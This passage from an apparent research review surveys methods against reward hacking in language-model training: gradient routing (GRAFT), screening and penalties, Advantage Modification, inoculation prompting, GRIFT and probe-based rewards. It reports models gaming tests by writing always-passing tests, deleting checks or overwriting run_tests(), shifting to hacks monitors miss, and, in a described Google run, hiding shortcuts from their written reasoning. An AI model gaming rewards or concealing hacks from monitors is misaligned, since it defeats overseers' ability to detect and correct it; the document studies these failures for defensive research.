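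LoRA adapters kept the behaviours apart less well than adapters made of neurons. Ward and colleagues think this is because two LoRAs change the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, every unflagged answer would give them identical gradients, and they would learn the same things. Adapters made of neurons have their own internal activations, so their gradients can differ.

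### The update rule

At each step, the model writes answers to the target problems with both adapters active. It also writes answers in a second setting, called the anchor environment, with F switched off. The gradients are

gradient for R = (unflagged + anchor) / N

gradient for F = (unflagged + 2 × flagged) / N

where each word stands for the summed gradients of those answers and N is the total number of answers. The anchor environment trains the model in the form in which people will use it, so it should contain no loophole. Without it, no part of the training would check that R works alone.

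The factor of 2 compensates for a flagged answer training only one of the two adapters, which would otherwise halve its effect on the model. Without this factor, flagged hacks would grow more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild reward penalty.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest, correct answer each earn 1, and an honest, wrong answer earns 0. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average of 0.75 and divides by its standard deviation of 0.43, which gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. R learns only from these two answers, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT instead subtracts the average of the unflagged answers, 0.5, before dividing by the same standard deviation, so the advantages become +1.15 and −1.15.

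The last change is to Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of answers and R's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its usual size. Adam would enlarge R's steps about tenfold, and the few unflagged answers, including any undetected hacks, would move R as far as a full batch normally does. Adam would also tend to cancel F's factor of 2. GRAFT therefore calculates the typical size from the gradient before masking or doubling, so R's steps stay small when most answers are flagged.

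### Hacks that the monitor can't see

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returned its solution and a program to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it used each number once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. After preliminary training on examples that included cheating, the model cheated 4.7% of the time and solved 60% of problems in a version without the loophole.

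With a reward penalty, the model stopped writing trivial tests but learned to delete the check, which it did in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model never hacked. With GRAFT, the model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers while F was in place. After F was deleted, it hacked in an average of 1.6% of answers over eight runs and solved 79% of the problems. Deleting F isn't enough by itself, because a version that trained both adapters on every answer still hacked about 22% of the time after F was deleted.

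Training only on the anchor environment, a set of ordinary programming problems, did not teach the model to hack but barely improved it at the task. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting (requesting the hack in the training prompt) both left more hacking than GRAFT did. But when only half the problems had a loophole, inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT.

This experiment doesn't show that R can resist hacks the monitor misses, because the model hardly produced any. Trivial tests already earned full reward, so the model had nothing to gain from deleting the check. F did learn something broader than trivial tests. On a different set of programming problems with a similar layout, the model hacked 39.6% of the time with F and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% before training. It mostly hard-coded the expected answers, a kind of hack that was absent from its training. But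 on four of five sets of prompts that looked less like the training prompts, F barely changed how often the model hacked.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simple environments where some hacks went undetected. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns extra reward for adding the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor misses "indeed". With a reward penalty, the model learned to add "indeed" consistently. With GRAFT, it used both flagged and unflagged words during training, but almost none of either after deletion. The results were similar in the other five environments.

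Two features of the design favoured GRAFT. The anchor environment was the target environment with a reward penalty, so R did receive some training against the monitor. Ward and colleagues also chose environments in which an unprotected model ends up hacking mostly in ways the monitor detects, which gives F plenty of labelled examples.

In an addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time when the words the monitor could detect were swapped with those it couldn't. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, where the monitor reportedly still caught a substantial share of the hacks. The outcome probably depends on the share caught during training, not at the start. GRAFT worked in the banana environment even though the monitor couldn't detect 80% of the untrained model's hacks.

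Even when the monitor was made to miss a random 90% of the hacks it could normally detect, GRAFT left less hacking than a reward penalty with the same monitor, though task performance was often somewhat worse.

### A 32-billion-parameter coding agent

In the largest test, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the hacking records and left the rest mixed in with the honest ones. They then gave the model 99 new tasks and a prompt telling it to look for exploits instead of doing the work.

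The GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The version without routing hacked on about 80% of the tasks, and both the untrained model and a model trained only on honest records hacked on about 30%. Without the prompt, nearly every method hacked less than about 5% of the time, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Ward and colleagues trained one model per method.

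GRAFT therefore made the model less willing to hack than it was before training, and deleting newly learned behaviour can't explain that. R may have learned to oppose F. If F made hacking too likely on the honest records, training would have pushed R the other way, and that opposition would remain after the developer deleted F. Preventative steering can overshoot for the same reason. Overshooting isn't always desirable, since a company testing its own software might want a model that looks for exploits when asked.

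### Three explanations for the missing hacks

Undetected hacks train both adapters, so R should learn something from each hack. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it learns so little. The first is that the model rarely tries undetected hacks, because detected hacks already earn the reward. This fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, but it can't explain why R learns little in supervised fine-tuning, where the records are fixed, or in the small environments where the model kept producing undetected hacks.

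The second reason is inoculation. F already makes undetected hacks likely, so each one leaves less error for R to correct. This keeps r at 0.34 in the simpler version of the second toy model. The third reason is absorption. F already has the relevant features, so a larger share of each update goes to it. This lowers r further, to 0.095.

The evidence that absorption happens in GRAFT is weak. In the coding experiment, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, in which F is first trained on labelled hacks and then frozen while R learns. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that such adapters suppress unwanted traits better on average than preventative steering or CAFT. GRAFT's advantage suggests that letting F continue to learn helps, but each method was run only once. In exploratory tests in small environments, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation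 in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had seen.

### Steering vectors in place of labels

In 2026, an independent researcher posted on a forum about an experiment in routing without labels. The plan was to compute a hacking direction from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions and use it to decide which answers to route. The experiment used Qwen3-4B in the environment where the model can overwrite run_tests(). To save time, the researcher added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of roughly 28 of the model's own answers.

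| Direction used for routing | Hacking after deletion |
|---|---|
| Cheating minus honest solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires minus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

A direction that contrasts vampires with werewolves is unrelated to cheating. It probably worked because the hacks came from another source, so anything that could distinguish the model's own writing from other text could also identify the hacks.

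The researcher then tested the directions on answers the model had written entirely by itself. No direction computed without labels exceeded 0.45 on a score that rewards precision, where 1 is perfect. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, so a single direction may be a poor way to recognize these hacks, however one finds it.

Finally, the researcher dropped routing and used the pairs only to set the adapters' starting weights, pointing one toward hacking and the other away from it. The model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters and 0.195 after the researcher deleted the hacking one. But when the researcher swapped the starting directions, the rate after deletion was 0.22, a difference of about one answer in an evaluation of 32 prompts. Much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of what the model had learned, as happened when Ward and colleagues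 deleted F without routing.

### When the behaviour leaks into the kept parameters

Routing reduces the training signal for learning the behaviour elsewhere only if the removable part can learn it well. In the Wikipedia experiment, the removable part could not learn biology well: even before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of the training. Much of the error remained, so any biology in unlabelled articles could still train the kept parameters. Shilov and colleagues enlarged the removable part and let biology text update some shared weights, which raised the 15% to 70%. But more biology ability also remained after deletion, equivalent to 12% of ordinary training instead of 1%.

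The kept part can also learn the behaviour directly if it trains alone on data that reward the behaviour. The removable part is then switched off, so its features can't reduce the error. The anchor environment is therefore a weak point in reinforcement learning, because a hack that earns reward there becomes more common in later answers and trains the kept part again. This is less of a problem in supervised fine-tuning, where the data don't change. In the coding experiment, the anchor examples were a random 1% of the unlabelled records, including hacks.

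Leaving out the anchor environment made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B, but in two of the six small environments it left the model almost unable to do its task after F was deleted. Unflagged answers train both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the task goes into F and is deleted along with the hacks.

GRAFT can also prevent the model from learning the task at all. In a harder version of a sorting problem, the model couldn't tell which prompts had a loophole, so it tried the hack on all of them. It never produced a correctly sorted list that training could reinforce, and because GRAFT doesn't change the reward, nothing discouraged the hack. A reward penalty did slightly better on this version.

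Deletion also brings the error back: in the second toy model, deleting f raises the loss from zero to 0.41, close to its starting value of 0.48. Further training on the same data would then teach the kept part the whole behaviour, so a developer who plans more training with the same loophole has to keep the removable part, and keep routing the gradient to it, until that training is finished.

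## Changing what the training rewards

Under gradient routing, as under projection, the unwanted behaviour still lowers the loss or raises the reward, and the developer controls only which parameters learn it. A developer can instead change the loss or the reward so that the behaviour no longer improves either, and training then doesn't push other parameters to learn it. This can fail if the monitor, the program or model that detects the behaviour, misses some forms of it, because training can then favour those forms.

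### Moving the minimum of the loss

In the toy model without a legitimate skill, the loss ½(1 − s)² is lowest when the behaviour's strength s is 1, and freezing the weight a did not move that minimum. Suppose the developer adds a penalty instead:

½(1 − s)² + ½ps²

This loss is lowest at s = 1/(1 + p). With p = 9, the minimum is at 0.1, where the network starts. The push on each weight is now its effect on s multiplied by (1 − s) − 9s, which is zero at s = 0.1. The push is therefore also zero on weights in the separate circuit and in any route to the behaviour that the developer doesn't know about.

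A much weaker penalty is enough if the network can also learn the legitimate skill. With p = 1, s ends at 0.5 without the skill but falls to 0 with it, because the skill can remove the error without adding to the penalty.

However, the penalty has to measure s itself. Suppose it measures only ac, the part of the behaviour that passes through the early layer, and misses kb, the part from the separate circuit. Training then reroutes the behaviour again, this time around the penalty, by bringing ac to 0 and raising b until kb is 1. The network shows the behaviour at full strength, and both the original loss and the penalty are zero.

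### Screening and penalties

*Steering RL Training* compares two ways of using a monitor in the environment where Qwen3-4B can overwrite run_tests(). Screening drops flagged answers from the group before GRPO calculates the advantages, so they contribute no gradient. A penalty keeps them but subtracts 3 points, the reward for a correct solution. Nearly every answer also earns 0.5 for its format, so a flagged hack scores 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that fails.

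Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem, of which one is correct, one is wrong and two are hacks. With a perfect monitor, the advantages are:

| Answer | No intervention | Screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Each hack | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

Like gradient projection, screening removes the push toward the hack and puts nothing in its place. The penalty reverses the push.

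The researchers ran each setup three times. With a perfect monitor, the model hacked in about 0% of its answers after training with the penalty and 0.9% after training with screening, compared with 79% after training with neither. Both versions also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

The 0.9% is informative because the monitor caught everything it was meant to catch. It flagged an answer only if the code failed the real tests. A correct answer that also overwrote run_tests() kept its full reward, and such answers became more common under screening. These unflagged answers could therefore reinforce the habit of overwriting the function, which produced a hack when the model couldn't solve the problem. With the penalty, the failed attempts trained the model against this habit.

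### Monitors that make mistakes

To imitate weaker monitors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the perfect monitor's labels. With 10% flipped, the penalty left an average of 15% hacking, nearly all of it from one of the three runs. The reward explains how this can happen. An undetected hack earns 3.5, so if the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

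This is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training still favours hacking on problems the model can't solve. If the monitor catches a fraction q of the hacks and the penalty is P, a hack earns 3.5 − qP on average. Training stops favouring hacks on these problems only when P is greater than 3/q, which is 3.33 for a monitor that catches 90%. With that monitor, a penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also take more reward from any honest answer the monitor flags.

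Only one penalty run in the whole benchmark ended above 20% hacking, and it had 10% of the labels flipped. Hacking should have spread more easily with 30% flipped, where a hack would earn 1.4 on average, so the average reward isn't the only factor. Whether the hack first appears early in a run, while the model still solves few problems, may depend largely on chance.

The next monitor was a linear probe on the activations of the original model. It was only about 80% accurate during training, but the penalty based on it brought hacking to 0%. No run had more than three hacks in its roughly 51,000 training answers. The researchers suggest the probe may respond to precursors of hacking. The kind of mistake a monitor makes may also matter. A monitor whose labels are flipped at random always misses some hacks, but a probe with the same accuracy can miss almost none if its mistakes are mostly honest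 answers wrongly flagged.

The language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, although the model learned less about coding. When it was used for screening instead, it failed in two of three runs.

Screening can fail abruptly because it shrinks the batch. Once the monitor removes more than half of the answers, a few undetected hacks supply much of the remaining gradient, because most honest answers to hard problems earn little reward. Four screening runs ended above 20% hacking. But at equal monitor accuracy, screened models scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than penalized ones, because penalizing a good answer by mistake teaches the model to avoid good code, while screening it out only loses that answer.

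### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, build a penalty from a direction in the activations. They gave small models write access to the test function without telling the models they could use it. Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, first rewrote the tests with checks that its own code failed. It then mostly tried to solve the problems, but from about step 25 it went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass.

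The return to hacking depended on how much reward the model could earn without hacking. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This matches the result from the toy model with a legitimate skill.

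To find a direction for taking shortcuts, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair describes exploiting a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes pursuing the real goal. The direction is the usual difference of averages, calculated from 60 pairs. It scored 97 at distinguishing hacks from other answers, where guessing would score 50.

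Their method, Advantage Modification, projects the activations for each answer onto this direction to get a score. It then compares the score with the others in the same GRPO group:

z = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a below-average score keep their reward. For the rest, there are two versions of the penalty:

additive: new reward = reward − αz

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

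The sigmoid function rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1 for large z, and α, which was 2 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the new rewards. The table gives the results after training with the loophole. Honest solving was measured separately, where the model could not change the tests.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
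|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Without the loophole, ordinary training brought honest solving to 15.2% for Phi-4-mini and 6.8% for Llama, so the multiplicative version recovered most of the lost ability. It also reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%.

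At α = 2, the multiplicative version, which Wu and Tang describe as a discount, is a penalty. The sigmoid of any positive z is more than 0.5, so the multiplier is negative for every answer with an above-average score. A successful hack normally gets a reward of 3.5, but at z = 1 this becomes 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. With α = 1 it would be about 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for an honest answer that runs but fails the tests. This difference probably explains why hacking in Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and then changed little.

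Comparing answers only within a group also has a drawback. If all sixteen answers are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward and the others lose theirs. Training then favours hacks that look less like shortcuts along this direction, which pushes the model toward concealing them. Some of the remaining hacking may have come from such groups, although the paper doesn't test this.

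Another problem is that the paper says the score uses activations from the last token of the prompt, and those activations can't depend on the answer that follows. All the answers in a GRPO group share one prompt, so they would all have the same score, z would be 0 and the method would do nothing. Even the additive version reduced hacking substantially, so the researchers probably read the score from the answer, most likely at its last token, as they did with the sentence pairs.

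### Suppressing the direction only during generation

One of the methods in the table removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its training answers. Hacking in Phi-4-mini fell only from 99.9% to 72.3%. Wu and Tang say it didn't fall further because the parameters stayed free to "route around the blocked direction". McGrath makes a similar claim about gradient projection.

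They report no test of this explanation. A test would look for a new direction that controls hacking in the suppressed model, or check whether the hacks it still wrote had normal scores along the old direction. They did find that the shortcut direction barely moved during ordinary training with the loophole (the cosine similarity between the directions before and after was at least 0.99). But nothing blocked the direction in those runs, so the result doesn't show how training responds when the direction is blocked.

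The failure can be explained without rerouting. Suppression makes hacks less likely while the model is writing, but any hack it still writes gets the full reward. If the update then runs without the suppression, as the description of the method suggests, training can strengthen hacking along the original direction. The rerouting explanation also can't apply to the judge's penalty, which Wu and Tang mention in the same sentence, because that penalty changes the reward and doesn't block any direction.

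### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the reward unchanged but adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, then leaves that request out when people use the model. The educational version of the insecure-code data was similar, because its users asked for vulnerable code.

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a request for bad code in the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and training has less to change in the weights. The changes it does make may also depend on the request being present. Preventative steering reduces the gradient in a similar way, but it adds a vector to the model's activations instead of adding words to the prompt.

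Two research groups named the method in October 2025. According to *Steering RL Training*, one of them reduced reward hacking in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning, but the results varied widely between prompts. Anthropic also used inoculation during reinforcement learning on a larger model, where it kept reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment.

The benchmark's own results were less encouraging. The researchers tried several system prompts, including one that told the model its sole objective was to pass the evaluation tests, another that invited it to exploit any loopholes, and some that explained the loophole. After training, they removed the prompt and measured how often the model hacked. In some runs the model rarely hacked, while in others it had learned the behaviour almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass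 the tests with an explanation of the loophole, so a developer would have to find the loophole before writing it. That prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may be part of the reason. When one of sixteen answers is a successful hack and the rest fail, its advantage is about +3.9. When fifteen are hacks, each has an advantage of only +0.26, but these also add up to 3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the benefit of making the behaviour common. The total push toward hacking is largest when half the answers are hacks and disappears only when all sixteen are. A prompt that makes hacking fairly common, but not nearly universal, could therefore increase this push.

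The benchmark did not measure whether inoculation prevented broader misalignment. Preventing that may be easier than preventing the hack itself, because the reward depends on the hack but not on the hostility or deceit that can come with it.

### Selecting examples by their gradients

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to decide which examples to train on. Its method, GRIFT, is designed to detect hacks that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. In one task, the prompt includes the answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. The model can copy the answer and write plausible working around it.

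GRIFT computes the gradient that would make each answer more likely, using small LoRA adapters in five layers. It compresses each gradient with a random matrix and scales it to length 1, so only its direction matters. A clustering algorithm then divides the gradients into two groups. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, labels one group as hacks based on the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group.

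On coding problems, GRIFT detected hacks with an F1 score of about 80%, where 100% would mean no missed hacks and no false alarms. TRACE, a method that checks how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. GRIFT worked less well once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because its clustering algorithm tends to make groups of similar size.

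To suppress hacking, the researchers stopped reinforcement learning before hacks became dominant and had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answer the training problems. They kept the answers that earned the reward, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy counts only problems that the model still answers correctly when the hint is wrong.

| Training | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, code |
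|---|---|---|
| No loophole in the data | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Selection by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Selection by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

GRIFT gave the best results, but it recovered only part of the ability the model would have gained without the loophole. Of the mathematics answers it selected, 88% were honest, so the model still trained on some hacks. GRIFT is a form of screening, so it does not train the model against the behaviour. Accuracy on coding prompts with the giveaway fell from 49.5% to 32.8%, which suggests that the model relied on the loophole less. On mathematics prompts with the giveaway, accuracy rose slightly, from 42.0% to 45.7%.

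Filtering once, before fine-tuning on fixed answers, has an advantage over using the same detector throughout reinforcement learning. The model can't respond to the filter by writing different answers, so training can't uncover new hacks whose gradients the detector is less likely to flag.

### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire's essay on "intentional design" proposes letting developers keep some of the lessons in a training example and discard others, rather than keeping or dropping the whole example. A person could give feedback such as "stop talking like a pirate", and an algorithm would find the parts of the gradient labelled as pirate speech and prevent the model from learning them. The essay also imagines a language model making these choices for every training example, guided by a written constitution.

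McGrath expects projection to fail at this selection and writes that other algorithms can do it, but names none and gives no results for the pirate example. McGrath's stated principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent by offering the network another way to satisfy the loss. A footnote gives two conventional ways to do this for pirate speech. The developer could write new solutions in plain English, or train the model to prefer plain solutions over pirate ones.

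A language model that supervised every update could reject only what it could recognise from the labels. The network could therefore still learn the behaviour through parts whose labels were missing or misleading.

### Rewarding a model with a frozen probe

The company's clearest experiment changes the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false statements. Even when a language model states a claim confidently, probes can often detect an internal sign that the claim is doubtful.

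One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and estimates whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a passage accordingly. A second pair of probes judges the retractions and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward. These probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search. Running them over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini each time.

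The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not how it represents a false claim internally. Another part of the reward, from a language-model judge, requires the text to be legible and on topic, which makes it harder to earn a high score with strange wording.

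The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, while the trained model on its own produced only 10% fewer. Another 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in what followed, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. When the original model wrote the corrections, the system still produced roughly 31% fewer false claims.

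The 10% improvement is the best measure of what the model learned to do without help. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests stayed about the same, except on MMLU, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Training rewarded the corrections and not the initial answers, so this modest improvement had to carry over from correcting answers to writing them.

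Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. After 360 steps of training, using the probes on these activations to choose the best of 32 corrections gave about the same success rate as using them on the frozen copy's activations. The researchers say that more training might change this. They used Gemini with web search both to label the probes' training data and to measure success, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation detecting it.

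### A penalty that taught silence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google saw the penalty hide the shortcuts it was meant to discourage. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

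Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop was in vocabulary, and openly discussed hacks didn't necessarily fall by as much. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, and open ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most hacks would still have been discussed openly, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have made it look as if hacking had fallen sharply.

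In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and mentioning it loses 0.5. A silent shortcut then earns 1, an open one earns 0.5 and an honest failure earns 0, so training favours leaving out the mention over giving up the shortcut. As with rerouting, this can happen without any intention to deceive.

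*Steering RL Training* contains weaker signs of the same thing. In runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. In another, where the monitor was a probe, the model added more comments to its code, including some that misdescribed what the code did. The researchers call this speculative because so few runs failed. A penalty also failed in the GRAFT experiments when the monitor could detect only some hacks, because the model switched to one that the monitor missed.

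### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

These results are the basis of the main objection to Goodfire's programme. Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, for example to find out whether it is lying. If developers train against the same tools, which some people call "the most forbidden technique", the model may learn to keep the unwanted behaviour but hide the signs of it.

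Goodfire replies that simple versions do fail in this way, but that its frozen probe kept working through billions of tokens of training. It also suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training, and slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length, to test the result. Goodfire accepts that this is hypothetical. Tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts might also fail together.

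*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post by a researcher who worked on CAFT, defends research on such methods but does not yet recommend using them on the most advanced models. It argues that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are more fragile than external ones. In line with the toy model, it adds that the detector must be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the network to do well. If the network can learn a good alternative, the detector only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn.

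The post separates several methods that critics often treat as one. A developer can differentiate through a probe, and the gradient then shows exactly how to change the activations to fool it. A developer can instead use the probe's score only as a reward, which gives the model much less information about the probe. The post's main concern is retraining the probe regularly during training. If a model learns to evade a single frozen probe, a new probe may still work on it, but repeated retraining could keep pushing the model until no simple probe works.

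Fel and colleagues' results with a small network give some support to that last concern. Repeated updates to the projection eventually pushed the blocked feature into a nonlinear form, although they were removing the feature rather than penalizing it.

One commenter disagreed about rewards and expected them to do more damage than gradients through a probe. Differentiating through one probe may only teach the model to defeat that probe, while a reward might teach it a more general way of hiding. According to another comment, ordinary reward models often end in a linear layer that works much like a probe, and years of training with them have not obviously made models unreadable. The available experiments don't settle this, because none of them compares the two methods on the same behaviour and then tests the trained models with new probes.

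Another critic was more concerned about how companies would use the results. The commenter argued that labs tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone proves that it causes concealment, so if a method appeared to stop reward hacking, they would probably use it without an independent detector to check it. The post's author replied that outside researchers could easily test for concealment, and that interpretability includes many tools, which would not necessarily all fail at once. The author also questioned how much would be lost if they did, since no existing lie detector is reliable enough to depend on.

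The risk depends partly on what the developer is trying to detect. In the hallucination experiment, Gemini could look up the facts on the web, so the evaluation could still have counted false claims from a model that had only learned to fool the probes. The coding benchmark had real tests for the same purpose. For a trait such as deceptiveness, a developer may have no comparable check, and the detector used in training may be the best one available.
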